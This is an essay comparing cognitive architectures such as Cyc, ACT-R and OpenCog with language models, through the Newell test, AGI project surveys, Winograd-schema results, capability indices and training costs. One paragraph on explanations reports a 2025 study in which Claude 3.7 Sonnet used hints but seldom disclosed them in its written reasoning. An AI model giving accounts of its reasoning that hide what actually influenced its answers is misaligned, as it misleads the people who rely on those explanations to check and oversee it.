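Newell complained that psychologists studied narrow questions and lost sight of the whole mind. They had many theories of short-term memory, for instance, but rarely asked whether a person with the memory they described could function intelligently. In 1980 and 1990 he listed 13 requirements for a complete theory. Anderson and Christian Lebiere, who also worked on ACT-R, reduced these to 12 in 2003, suggested how to judge each one, and called the result the Newell test.

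They applied it to ACT-R and to classical connectionism, their name for the simpler kinds of neural network that psychologists used at the time.

| Requirement | What to check | Neural networks | ACT-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible behaviour | Can it learn almost any task, with some lapses? | mixed | better |
| Real-time operation | Is it as fast as people? | worse | best |
| Adaptive behaviour | Does its behaviour work in the real world? | better | better |
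| Vast knowledge | How does performance change as knowledge grows? | worse | mixed |
| Dynamic behaviour | Can it cope with unpredictable surroundings? | mixed | better |
| Combining knowledge | Can it manage everyday inference and analogy? | worse | mixed |
| Natural language | Could it take a language test? | better | worse |
| Consciousness | Does it explain effects such as subliminal perception? | worse | worse |
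| Learning | Does it cover the main kinds of human learning? | better | better |
| Development | Does it explain how children's abilities develop? | better | worse |
| Evolution | Does it relate to evolution and other animals? | worst | worst |
| Brain | Do its parts match parts of the brain? | best | worse |

The grades only rank each theory's own strengths and weaknesses. Every theory must get one "best", four "better", two "mixed", four "worse" and one "worst". Anderson and Lebiere first gave ACT-R letter grades. They switched to rankings when reviewers persuaded them to include a second theory, because they did not think they should grade their own theory against a rival.

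That was honest, but it means the table can't show which theory is ahead. It also can't measure progress over time, because a theory that improved equally on all 12 requirements would keep the same grades.

The reasons for the grades are more informative than the grades themselves. ACT-R got "mixed" for vast knowledge because its recall methods should in principle work on a large scale, but nearly all the models built with it had used little knowledge. Somebody had loaded an electronic dictionary of more than 400,000 items into it, but the results still needed analysis. Neural networks got "worse" for vast knowledge, partly because new learning could overwrite old. They got "better" for language, even though Anderson and Lebiere thought they were hardly ready for the SAT, the US university entrance test. Today's language models, much larger neural networks of a later design, do well on it.

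The criteria on development, evolution and the brain matter for a theory of people, but a machine could be generally intelligent without meeting any of them, so a version of the test for Cyc and OpenCog should leave them out. Cyc might do worse on the vast knowledge criterion than the size of its knowledge base suggests. That criterion concerns how performance changes as knowledge grows, and in the Halo examination Cyc's large knowledge base slowed it down without measurably improving its answers.

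A related proposal from 1992, the Cognitive Decathlon, would have added up a system's scores on many tasks. Entrants would have competed only with other all-round systems, not with specialised programs. This would have removed one of Goertzel and Wigmore's objections to testing unfinished systems, that a narrow program could win any single event, but it would not have helped a system that could do very little until it was complete.

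### Forty years of cognitive architectures

Kotseruba and Tsotsos covered far more projects. They found 195 architectures in 17 surveys and other sources, and estimated that about 300 existed. They included 84, of which 49 were still active. To be included, an architecture needed working software, several peer-reviewed papers and at least one practical application, with some exceptions for recent projects. The sample omits designs that never got that far, so it probably makes the field look more successful than it was.

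The 84 architectures had more than 900 applications between them. Over a third of these reproduced psychological experiments, and nearly a quarter involved robots. Vision was the sense implemented most often, but more than half of the architectures used simulated images or descriptions instead of a camera. About a third could monitor their own reasoning in some way, and only seven had produced or modelled anything creative, such as music or a sudden insight into a problem.

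These totals are useful for finding neglected subjects, but they can make an architecture look more capable than it is. Kotseruba and Tsotsos credited each architecture with every ability that any program built on it had shown. Soar, for example, has no built-in system for processing data from physical sensors, but Rosie, a program built on Soar, does. If one Soar program plays a board game and another understands simple commands in Spanish, Soar is credited with both abilities, even if no single program has both.

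Most of the architectures needed a separate model, settings or knowledge base for each new task. One exception was SPA, a simulation of brain cells that could perform eight unrelated tasks without any changes. The number of tasks one unchanged program can do is a much better measure of progress toward general intelligence than the number of applications.

The 900 applications also rarely allowed direct comparisons, because the projects shared hardly any tests. The psychological experiments had little overlap. Several architectures solved the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs, but their developers compared the results with different human data.

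Kotseruba and Tsotsos concluded that no system was close to having even the limited range of abilities they had examined. They left out the work of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, because it had produced separate programs for particular problems instead of a unified model of intelligence. That was reasonable in 2016, but a survey without deep learning can't show whether cognitive architectures are catching up with it or falling behind. They also noted that specialised AI already matched or beat people at some tasks, such as recognising faces.

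One review covered OpenCog's design under the name CogPrime. The reviewers also wrote that another survey had presented Cyc as an architecture for general intelligence, although Cyc's developers had not claimed it was one. The reviewers were mistaken, since Lenat had predicted in the 1990s that Cyc would lead to a "generally intelligent artifact".

### Counting the projects

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American research organisation, has tried to list every active AGI project to learn who might build such a system, where, and with what precautions. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) lists 45 projects in 30 countries. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) lists 72 in 37 countries.

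A project qualified if it described its work as AGI or was trying to build something that people consider AGI, human-level AI or superintelligence. It also needed a visible sign of activity within the last three years, such as a paper, blog post or website update, but this did not have to show progress. A project that disbanded in 2019 still counted as active in 2020. Deep-learning groups counted only if they explicitly said they were trying to build AGI, because there were too many others to examine one by one.

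The apparent growth of 60 percent between the two surveys came almost entirely from a better search. For the second survey, Fitzgerald and colleagues also searched a database of companies and the software-sharing site GitHub. They found 25 more projects active in 2017, which raised that year's total to 70. By this count, the field grew by only two projects in three years.

It may even have shrunk. Of the 45 projects on the original list, 33 were still active in 2020. Of the 25 added later, 24 were still active, probably because projects that had closed were harder to find. If the added projects had really closed at the same rate as the others, the 24 survivors would imply about 33 projects in 2017:

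```
Survival rate on the original list:       33 / 45   = 73%
Added projects active in 2017:            24 / 0.73 = 33
Estimated total for 2017:                 45 + 33   = 78
Projects found in 2020:                               72
```

The difference between 78 and 72 is too small to prove a decline, because the added projects were mostly small companies, which may have closed at a different rate. Fitzgerald and colleagues thought they had missed few projects from 2017, since company profiles and code usually stay online, but they estimated that about six projects active in 2020 were not yet visible.

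### How the survey measured size

The 2020 survey put each project into one of five size bands, based mainly on its full-time staff. It also considered part-time staff, outside collaborators, publications, funding and achievements.

| Size band | Approximate full-time staff | Projects in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 5 or fewer | 30 |
| Small-medium | 5–15 | 23 |
| Medium | 15–30 | 13 |
| Medium-large | 30–50 | 2 |
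| Large | 50 or more | 4 |

The four large projects were DeepMind, OpenAI, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project. The last two were attempts to simulate the brain. Cyc, OpenCog, SingularityNET, Soar, ACT-R and NARS were all medium or smaller. Cycorp may have had more than 30 employees, but the survey tried to count only the part of each organisation that worked on AGI. The next table shows the survey's other classifications of these projects.

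| Project | Home | Size | Military connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyc | company | medium or smaller | yes |
| OpenCog | nonprofit | medium or smaller | not established |
| SingularityNET | company and nonprofit | medium or smaller | not established |
| Soar | university and company | medium or smaller | yes |
| ACT-R | university | medium or smaller | yes |
| NARS | university | medium or smaller | not established |
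| DeepMind | company owned by Google | large | not established |
| OpenAI | company and nonprofit | large | not established |

A military connection could be as slight as a research grant, but Cyc's was more practical because it had worked on terrorism analysis for US defence agencies.

Nearly three quarters of the AGI projects in the survey had about 15 people or fewer. The survey grouped projects into size bands, and the top band started at about 50 people, so a project with 60 staff would have been in the same band as one with 1,000. Fitzgerald and colleagues warned that size was only a rough and possibly misleading guide to a project's ability to build AGI. Talent, computing power, management and the quality of the design also matter, but the researchers could not judge these from public information.

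The survey presents its count of 72 projects as a minimum because it used only published material and searches mainly in English. Some classifications, such as which projects counted as AGI research, also depended on personal judgement.

### What happened to the projects

Several of the 12 projects that dropped off the 2017 list did so for reasons unrelated to whether their designs worked. The head of SNePS retired, the heads of Icarus and MicroPsi took other jobs, and Microsoft bought Maluuba. Small academic projects often depend on one person, so their closure is weak evidence against their ideas. Cycorp's survival is also only weak evidence that the ideas behind Cyc are right.

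No equally complete list seems to exist for 2026. If the 72 projects from 2020 closed at the same rate as those on the original list, about 39 would still be active. OpenCog continues as Hyperon, and Cyc's current state is unclear. The Human Brain Project ended in 2023, when its European funding ran out.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind now build some of the world's most capable AI systems. The two brain-simulation projects were in the same size category in 2020 but produced nothing comparable, so a large staff was not enough to produce such systems.

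### Research programmes that grow or stagnate

A list of projects shows which ones survive, but not whether their ideas are improving. The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos proposed a way to judge this. He described a research programme as having a hard core of ideas that its supporters won't give up and a protective belt of lesser assumptions that they can change when a prediction fails.

A classic example comes from nineteenth-century astronomy, when Uranus did not move quite as Newton's laws seemed to predict. Astronomers kept the laws and dropped a lesser assumption, that they knew of all the planets. They calculated where another planet would have to be, and in 1846 observers found Neptune close to that position. The change explained the old failure and also led to a new prediction that turned out to be true. Lakatos called a programme progressive if its changes lead to successful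 new predictions, and degenerating if they only repair old failures.

Newell wanted people to judge cognitive architectures as Lakatosian research programmes because no single experiment can refute an architecture. If a Soar model of memory fails, the fault may lie in the model and not in Soar. In *Cognitive architectures as Lakatosian research programmes*, Cooper (2006) examined the histories of Soar and ACT-R. Both broadly fitted Lakatos's description, but both had also made some changes that count as pseudo-scientific by his criteria, and Soar had made more of them. This finding weakened Newell's defence of Soar but did not show that the architecture was useless.

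A year later, *The role of falsification in the development of cognitive architectures* (Cooper, 2007) argued that such theories can still be scientific if their developers follow Lakatos's principles. Developers should state clearly which ideas they will keep and how they plan to develop the rest. Outsiders can then judge a programme partly by how well those plans lead to new explanations.

Schultheis's *Computational and Explanatory Power of Cognitive Architectures* applied this approach to recent work on ACT-R. ACT-R's hard core includes the separation of facts from rules, which had not changed since 1976. Its protective belt includes the formulas for choosing between rules and about 50 adjustable settings. Of 35 papers that presented ACT-R models in 2007 and 2008, 17 considerably changed the belt, for example by adding a new module.

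New modules may have improved ACT-R, but researchers rarely checked whether each new version could still explain everything that earlier versions had explained. If one version explains 20 findings, and the next explains five new ones but only ten of the original 20, the total falls from 20 to 15. Developers could check for such losses by rerunning their old models on each new version.

Schultheis also doubted whether ACT-R ruled out enough possible results. If people take longer over task A than task B, but a modeller could just as easily get ACT-R to take longer over B, then matching the real result explains little. To show how flexible ACT-R was, Schultheis wrote two very different ACT-R programs, each able in principle to carry out any computation. The same calculation could therefore take very different amounts of time depending on which program ran it.

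Anderson and Lebiere had considered ACT-R's speed predictions its greatest strength, because every step takes a fixed time. They reported that their undergraduates could build models that predicted people's reaction times without adjusting any settings to fit the data. This is a good answer to Schultheis if the students chose the steps before seeing the results, since a modeller who already knows the reaction times can keep trying different steps until the total fits.

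### Cyc as a research programme

Cyc's hard core was Lenat's belief that a machine needs a huge stock of explicit common sense before it can learn well on its own. Its protective belt included the notation, the methods of reasoning and the amount of knowledge required. Cyc's staff changed all three. They replaced frames with predicate logic, gave up numerical degrees of certainty, and added more than a thousand specialised inference engines.

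Many of these were good engineering decisions, but they mostly solved problems the team had already met. They did not lead to a new prediction about intelligence that outsiders could test and that a rival theory would have got wrong.

The changes to the required amount of knowledge look worse by Lakatos's standard. When Cyc had a million axioms and still did not learn by reading, Lenat kept the theory and raised the target. With the higher target, the theory predicted that Cyc would start learning later, but this didn't happen either.

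Cyc's best candidate for a successful prediction is its lead after the scenario changed in the Pentagon's 1998 test. The lead would have been stronger evidence for Lenat's theory if he had predicted its size.

The Halo examination was a good opportunity for Cycorp to make such a prediction. If chemistry was the wrong subject for showing the value of common sense, Cycorp could have named a better one, predicted by how much Cyc would outscore a system without common sense, and asked Vulcan to run the examination again.

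## Common-sense benchmarks and language models

Lenat claimed that a program could not work out from word statistics what an ambiguous pronoun refers to, and outsiders could test this part of his theory without access to Cyc. In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque turned such pronouns into a test for AI. By the end of 2019, a language model was getting 90 percent of the questions right.

### The councilmen and the demonstrators

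The test takes its name from Terry Winograd, whose 1972 doctoral thesis included this example:

> The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence.

In the sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", "they" means the councilmen. Officials might refuse a permit because they expect a group to be violent, but they would rarely refuse one because the group was afraid. If "feared" becomes "advocated", "they" means the demonstrators, because officials have a reason to refuse a group that calls for violence and would have less reason to refuse if they favoured violence themselves.

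A Winograd schema is a pair of nearly identical sentences containing a pronoun that refers to something different in each. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, list the conditions a good pair has to meet. Simple features of the nouns must not reveal what the pronoun refers to. A sentence about women who stop taking pills because "they" are pregnant fails this condition, since pills can't be pregnant. How often words appear together must not reveal it either, which rules out a sentence about whether a racing car or a school bus was going "fast", since "fast" appears more often with racing cars.

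The testers pick one sentence from each pair at random. A fixed rule, such as always choosing the nearer noun, is right for one sentence and wrong for the other, so it scores about 50 percent.

By these standards, the horse and barn example in Lenat and Marcus's essay is a poor schema, because barns don't have heads and horses don't have roofs. Lenat gave a better one in *Sometimes the Veneer of Intelligence is Not Enough*: "Fred was mad at Sam because he stole his lunch." Sam is the thief, but changing "because" to "so" makes Fred the thief. The example is better because either man could own or steal a lunch. Lenat thought readers solve it by reasoning from general knowledge, such as that people are likely to be angry with someone who stole from them.

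Cyc would need rules about permits, fear and violence to handle Winograd's sentence. A language model can do it without any explicit rules. A program replaces the pronoun with each candidate in turn:

```
... a permit because the councilmen feared violence.
... a permit because the demonstrators feared violence.
```

The model calculates how probable each version is from patterns in its training text, and the program chooses the more probable one.

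### From guessing to 90 percent

Good schemas were hard to write. Davis, who wrote most of the original collection, managed about three an hour. The organisers therefore started their only competition, in 2016, with 60 pronoun problems taken from existing texts such as children's books. NYU's *The Winograd Schema Challenge* records a cash prize for human-level performance.

IEEE Spectrum illustrated the problems with a story in which a rich old man helps Babar the elephant. To tell which of them "likes to make people happy", a reader must know that gifts make people happy and that a rich man can afford to give them.

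The best of the six systems scored 58 percent. Most of the others used knowledge written by hand only for the examples already published, and they did no better than chance on new ones. They failed because their preparation was too narrow, a problem Cyc's general rules were meant to avoid.

| Date | Test | System | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 60 pronoun problems | best of six competitors | 58% |
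| 2018 | original Winograd schemas | first system to beat chance | 57.1% |
| May 2019 | original Winograd schemas | language model adapted by Kocijan's team | 72.5% |
| November 2019 | original Winograd schemas | RoBERTa, a language model | 90.1% |
| 2019 | WinoGrande, a harder set | best model at the time | 79.1% |
| 2023 | WinoGrande | GPT-4 | 87.5% |

People score about 95 percent on the original Winograd schemas and 94 percent on WinoGrande. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) reports the 2018 score, and *WinoWhat* (2025) reports the WinoGrande scores.

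In 2011 the researcher Ed Hovy suggested that a clever graduate student with the right resources might beat the challenge. Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when his team scored 72.5 percent on it.

### Whether the scores were real

Some of the original schemas turned out to contain statistical clues. One describes a tree that crashes through a roof, so that "it" needs to be "repaired". People write about repairing roofs far more often than repairing trees. Researchers found 37 such sentences among the 273 in the standard set. But these can't explain RoBERTa's score, even if it got every one of them right:

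```
All sentences:                246 of 273 = 90.1%
Without the 37 easy ones:     209 of 236 = 88.6%
```

The test's scoring was also lenient. A program that gives the same answer to both sentences of every pair scores 50 percent, even though it ignores the one word that matters. If a pair counted only when both answers were right, that program would score zero and random guessing would score 25 percent. A model that gets 90 percent of single sentences right would get between 80 and 90 percent of pairs right.

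Leaked answers were a more serious problem. The schemas had been on the web for years, and some training sets for pronoun problems contained sentences nearly identical to those in the test. According to Kocijan and colleagues, a 2021 analysis led by Yanai Elazar corrected for leaks, clues and lax scoring together, and the models' performance dropped significantly. Elazar's team focused on models with extra training on similar questions, so its results are weaker evidence about later models that had no such training.

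In *WinoGrande*, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2019) tried to build a test without such weaknesses. They paid members of the public to write about 44,000 new problems and had other people check them. *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (2020) describes how they then removed the easy ones. RoBERTa turned each problem into a list of numbers, and many simple programs predicted the answer from those numbers. A problem became a candidate for removal if more than three quarters of the programs got it right. After many rounds, 12,282 problems remained.

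The filter relied on RoBERTa, so it probably made the test harder for RoBERTa than for people. That may account for some of the gap between RoBERTa's 79.1 percent and people's 94 percent. Kocijan and colleagues also thought that many of the new problems were flawed and fell well short of Levesque's conditions. GPT-4 got 87.5 percent after seeing only a few examples in its instructions, so a high score did not require thousands of practice questions. GPT-4 came out in 2023, so the remaining gap of 6.5 points does not show how current models perform.

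*WinoWhat* reworded WinoGrande problems without changing their meaning, and models did significantly worse on the new wording. It also searched training data for the original sentences and found that memorisation seemed to make little difference. The models were apparently sensitive to the wording itself, which is a weakness in a test of common sense.

### Success without understanding

Kocijan and colleagues concluded that the challenge was easy for people and easy to score, as its creators intended, but did not adequately test common sense. Their conclusion is more convincing because two of them, Davis and Leora Morgenstern, had helped develop the challenge.

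The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in 2011 that engineers would find clever tricks for this one kind of sentence and learn nothing about understanding. Others had suggested asking for explanations as well as answers, but the organisers decided against this because they had no clear way to grade explanations.

The best-known Winograd schema is about a trophy that doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too large. Someone who understands this can also pack a suitcase, follow a film in which someone packs one, or program a robot to do it. A model might get the pronoun right and fail at all of these other tasks. The original schemas also covered little of everyday life. They hardly touched on farming or knitting, for example, and only one was about people's beliefs about other people's beliefs.

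It was reasonable in 2022 to doubt that the models' knowledge went much beyond the test, but it is much less reasonable now. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, quotes Anthropic's account of its language model Claude Fable 5.2 controlling robots that solved a puzzle cube and unscrewed a bottle cap. The model also improved at robot tasks it had never been specifically trained on. These are the developer's own demonstrations, but they involve the kind of transfer that Kocijan and colleagues thought was missing.

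Whether the models understand matters less for Lenat's argument. He claimed that a reader needs common sense to resolve such pronouns and that people have to enter it by hand. The first claim could still be true, because a model may pick up the relevant common sense from text. The second was wrong, since nobody gave RoBERTa a rule about permits and violence.

### Cyc's missing score

Cyc has no known published score on the original Winograd schemas or on WinoGrande. Its limited ability to read English doesn't fully explain this. Cycorp's staff could have translated 100 Winograd sentences into CycL, as they did with the Halo chemistry questions, and left the pronoun in each as a variable for Cyc to fill in. That would have tested Cyc's common sense separately from its reading.

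A test of a hundred sentences would have been large enough. Kocijan and colleagues point out that if a program gets half of them right, there is practically no chance that its true accuracy matches people's.

In *WWTS (What Would Turing Say?)*, Lenat (2016) argued that the field needed a good "Is it AI yet?" test more than ever, because so many researchers were spending their time on the "shallow processing of big data". A good Cyc score in that year's competition, where the best rival scored only 58 percent, would have been excellent evidence for his position.

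### Sixteen abilities

By 2023 language models were so good at conversation that Lenat and Marcus compared Cyc with them on other grounds. They listed 16 abilities that a general AI should have before anyone relies on it where mistakes have serious consequences. They wrote that language models struggled with most of these, and that Cycorp had found engineering solutions for all of them. The table shows the evidence they gave for Cyc.

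| Ability | Example or meaning | Evidence given for Cyc |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | answering "why?" repeatedly, down to basic facts | complete record of each argument |
| Deduction | countries have borders, so Andorra does | worked example about a smiling parent |
| Induction | one new animal has eight legs, so most of its kind do | none |
| Analogy | comparing distant subjects | none |
| Inference to the best explanation | these are probably yesterday's chairs | causes proposed for genetic diseases |
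| Modelling other minds | speaking more simply to a child | separate contexts for people's beliefs |
| "Every" and "some" | every Swede has a king; every Swede has a mother | the language CycL distinguishes them |
| Hopes, beliefs and plans | Ukraine hopes that the US believes something | CycL allows statements about statements |
| Changing one's mind | withdrawing an answer after new information | rules with exceptions |
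| Arguments for and against | choosing a college | prefers more specific arguments |
| Context | cheering at a match but not in class | about 10,000 named contexts |
| Self-knowledge | knowing what one doesn't know | abandons methods that take too long |
| Ethics | keeping promises, with exceptions | none |
| Speed | fast enough for the task | hundred-step arguments in seconds |
| Language and senses | conversation, vision, movement | language "often not good enough" |
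| Broad knowledge | common sense plus access to facts | tens of millions of assertions |

This list is useful, but the comparison was not controlled. The evidence for Cyc was its designer's description of how it worked, while the evidence against language models was a collection of their mistakes. ChatGPT had said that Romeo kills himself at the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, then that there was no way to know whether he dies in the play. It also gave a wrong answer about whether Vladimir Putin believes that cats can breathe. Nobody reported how Cyc would have answered these questions, or how often either system was wrong on a fixed set of them.

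### How the criticisms have aged

Language models now reason through several steps, whereas Lenat and Marcus described earlier ones as mostly remembering and repeating text. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems, with the hardest in its fourth tier. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5* reports that this model, released in November 2025, scored 5 percent on that tier, and that the best score by any model so far is 100 percent. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports an intermediate score of 88 percent. Mowshowitz adds that Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics, whose answers it could not have remembered.

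The criticism about explanations has held up better. Cyc's record lists the rules its inference engine used. A language model's explanation is more generated text, which may not match the computation that produced the answer. Anthropic tested this in 2025 by adding hints to questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about a quarter of the time. Later models may disclose more of what influenced their answers, but their explanations are still generated text rather than a log of the computation.

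How much this matters depends on why someone wants the explanation. A mathematician can check a proof line by line without knowing how its author found it. But a bank that rejects a loan application should give its real reason, so Cyc's log is more useful in that case.

The *WinoWhat* results support Lenat and Marcus on consistency, at least for the models of early 2025, since a change of wording should not change the answer. Cyc should give the same answer whenever it receives the same formal question, but two English versions of a question might lead to different formal questions. Cycorp has not published a test of this.

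Invented facts were still common in 2025 and were among the main faults in GPTKB v1.5, the knowledge base researchers extracted from GPT-4.1. A year later, Ethan Mollick wrote in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the gaps in Fable 5.2's abilities were "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". He was describing extensive use of one model, not a measured error rate, but the same claim about ChatGPT would have seemed odd in 2023.

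Many tests also reward models for making up answers, because they count only the correct ones. Suppose one model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and says it doesn't know the rest, while another answers 70 correctly and makes up the other 30. The second model scores higher, but a hospital might well prefer the first because it gave no wrong answers.

### Joining Cyc to a language model

Lenat and Marcus did not want Cyc to replace language models. They proposed five ways to combine them:

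- Cyc checks a model's statements and rejects false ones.
- Cyc generates millions or billions of obvious truths that people rarely write down, and developers train models on them.
- A model translates English into draft CycL, which Cyc corrects and adds to its knowledge base.
- Cyc works out what follows from a conversation and passes its conclusions to the model.
- Cyc looks for an explanation of a pattern that statistics have found.

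The last proposal had a precedent in a project for the US National Library of Medicine, in which Cyc looked for chains of causes behind statistical links between patients' mutations and their diseases. For one patient with early osteoporosis, the chain ran from a mutation through a gene and a protein to the loss of bone. It also implied that the patient would have slightly raised vitamin D, which researchers could check in the records. This is a good use of explicit reasoning, because a coincidence is unlikely to produce a chain whose other predictions also come true.

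Translation into CycL looked less ready. Cycorp asked GPT-3 to translate the question of whether somebody had touched a blue object in Paris on a certain date. The result looked impressive until the staff noticed that it represented the date, rather than a person, as touching the object. GPT-3 was already old by then, and a current model would probably do much better if given a description of CycL.

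The first proposal has a limit that better models won't remove. Common sense can show that cats breathe, but it can't show that a medical article doesn't exist. ChatGPT had invented such an article, with a plausible title, a real journal and the names of real researchers. Cyc would have to look up the article to catch the error, and a language model with a search engine can do that too. Cyc also couldn't reject every statement it failed to prove, because its knowledge has gaps and it would reject many true statements.

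Lenat died a month after the essay appeared. The obvious way to test the proposals is to give the same language model the same questions with and without Cyc, then count the errors Cyc corrects and the correct answers it makes wrong. No such result is known. Other researchers have since combined language models with proof checkers, which are much narrower than Cyc.

### Progress that anyone can follow

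The progress of language models is much easier to follow than Cyc's because several organisations publish regular measurements. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale by estimating each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together. Two models can be compared even if they weren't tested on the same benchmarks, provided other models link them. For example, if models A and B were both tested on mathematics, and B and C were both tested on programming, B's results help place A and C on the same scale.

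When Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, it scored 152, second to a model that scored 153. A year later the best score was 173, and Opus 4.5 had fallen to 61st out of 240. No company now stays ahead for long; Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led for about a year from March 2023, but the next-longest lead lasted little more than three months.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures a model's time horizon. Its 2025 paper defined this as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. The best models had a horizon of roughly an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the best public models at up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, most of them involving software. The horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

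METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also provides the raw data and analysis code, so others can check the results. ErnestScribbler (2026) checked them in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The horizons themselves were much less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon estimated at 27 hours could really be anything from 12 to 62 hours.

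### Why Cyc and OpenCog have no such record

Cyc can't be placed on Epoch's index because it has no known results on the benchmarks that the index uses. Testing Cyc on METR's tasks would be even harder, because they are English instructions for work on a computer, and Cycorp's staff would have to translate each one for Cyc.

Secrecy is only part of the reason. OpenAI and Anthropic don't release their best models either, but they sell access to them, so an evaluator can test a model on thousands of questions without seeing how it works. Cycorp could have sold answers from Cyc in the same way.

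OpenCog's code is public, but for most of the project's history there was no complete system to test. Its recent agent, OmegaClaw, could now attempt METR's tasks, and its results could be compared with those of the same language model working alone.

### Where scores still mislead

A single score can hide large differences between subjects. Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Epoch's index with 166, two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. GPT-6 Astra was the best model at mathematics but scored three points below Fable 5.1 at software engineering.

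Progress has been fastest where a computer can check the answer, which lets developers train a model by having it try many times and rewarding its successes. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in mathematics and programming, and warned that it might not extend to other work. METR's latest tests included some tasks that need judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

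Language models also struggle with ordinary office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that charts like METR's greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. The best evidence for this is in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which covers the company's own research. In October 2026, agents completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight hours. That suggests a time horizon of about three hours, far below METR's 27 hours. The agents did much better at monitoring training runs (79 percent) than at writing the code that runs finished models (25 percent).

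The two horizons are not strictly comparable, because the tasks, the models and the estimates of human time all differed. METR's tasks are self-contained, while a researcher's may depend on a conversation from last week or on how a colleague likes things done. Naam is right that nobody should read 27 hours as the length of job a company can hand to a model. But OpenAI's figure for the two-to-four-hour tasks had been only 23 percent in March, so success on real work doubled in seven months.

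## Does money explain the difference?

The companies that lead these charts now spend more in a week than Cyc did in 35 years. Supporters of Cyc or OpenCog can therefore argue that the two projects lag only because they had too little money, and that nobody has fairly tested their methods.

### The sums on one scale

Cyc's reported $200 million mixes dollars from 1984 with dollars from 2019, which bought less than half as much. Converting each period's spending at roughly the average price level for that period gives about $310 million in 2023 dollars, or $9 million a year.

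```
1984–1994:    $10 million × 2.4  =  $24 million
1995–2002:    $50 million × 1.85 =  $93 million
2003–2019:   $140 million × 1.4  = $196 million
Total:       $200 million        = about $310 million
```

OpenCog's total is unknown. SingularityNET's token sale of 2017 raised about $44 million in 2023 dollars, and OpenCog received only part of it.

Developers rarely reveal what a language model cost to train, so outsiders estimate it. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) adds the cost of the electricity used during a training run to the value the hardware lost in that time. Chips lose about 28 percent of their value in a year because better ones come out. By this method, GPT-4's final run cost about $40 million, though the hardware would have cost about $800 million to buy. Estimates based on rental prices are about twice as high on average.

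Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) reports that training GPT-6 Astra cost an estimated $500 million to $1 billion. The range comes from multiplying 100,000 chips by 90 to 120 days and an assumed price of $2.50 to $3.50 per chip-hour. Infobae does not name the estimator, but the figure is plausible. Epoch AI used two methods to estimate the cost of training Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, and got $490 million both times. Poleg finds in *The price of the frontier* that the cost of the most expensive training run has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4, after adjusting for inflation.

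The table also includes an estimate for GPT-2 from Stanford University's AI Index. Figures after 2023 are not adjusted for inflation, which makes little difference because prices rose only about 10% between 2023 and 2026.

| Project | Date | Cost | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyc | 1984–2019 | $310 million | the whole project |
| Cyc, average year | 1984–2019 | $9 million | the whole project |
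| OpenCog | since 2008 | unknown | part of a $44 million token sale, plus other support |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | $50,000 | final training run |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | $4 million | hardware for the whole development |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | $40 million | final training run |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | $90 million | hardware for the whole development |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | $490 million | final training run |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | $500 million to $1 billion | final training run |

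### From one run to a whole laboratory

For GPT-3 and three other models, Cottier and colleagues estimated the cost of experiments, failed attempts and research staff as well as the final training run. Hardware made up 47 to 64 percent of the total, so GPT-3 probably cost $6 million to $9 million, no more than Cyc spent in an average year. By the same calculation, GPT-4 cost $140 million to $190 million, or about half of what Cyc had spent by 2019.

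These totals are probably too low, because a laboratory also pays for research that never leads to a released model. Denain and Wu estimated in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (2026) that OpenAI spent $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only 9.6 percent went to the final runs of released models. The rest went to other work, including smaller experiments, artificial training data and unreleased models. The share was 12.3 percent at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6 percent at its competitor MiniMax.

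If GPT-4's final run also used about a tenth of the computing behind the model, all of that computing cost around $400 million, more than Cyc's lifetime total. The same adjustment matters less for GPT-3, whose computing would have cost about $40 million in total even if the whole $4 million had gone on the final run.

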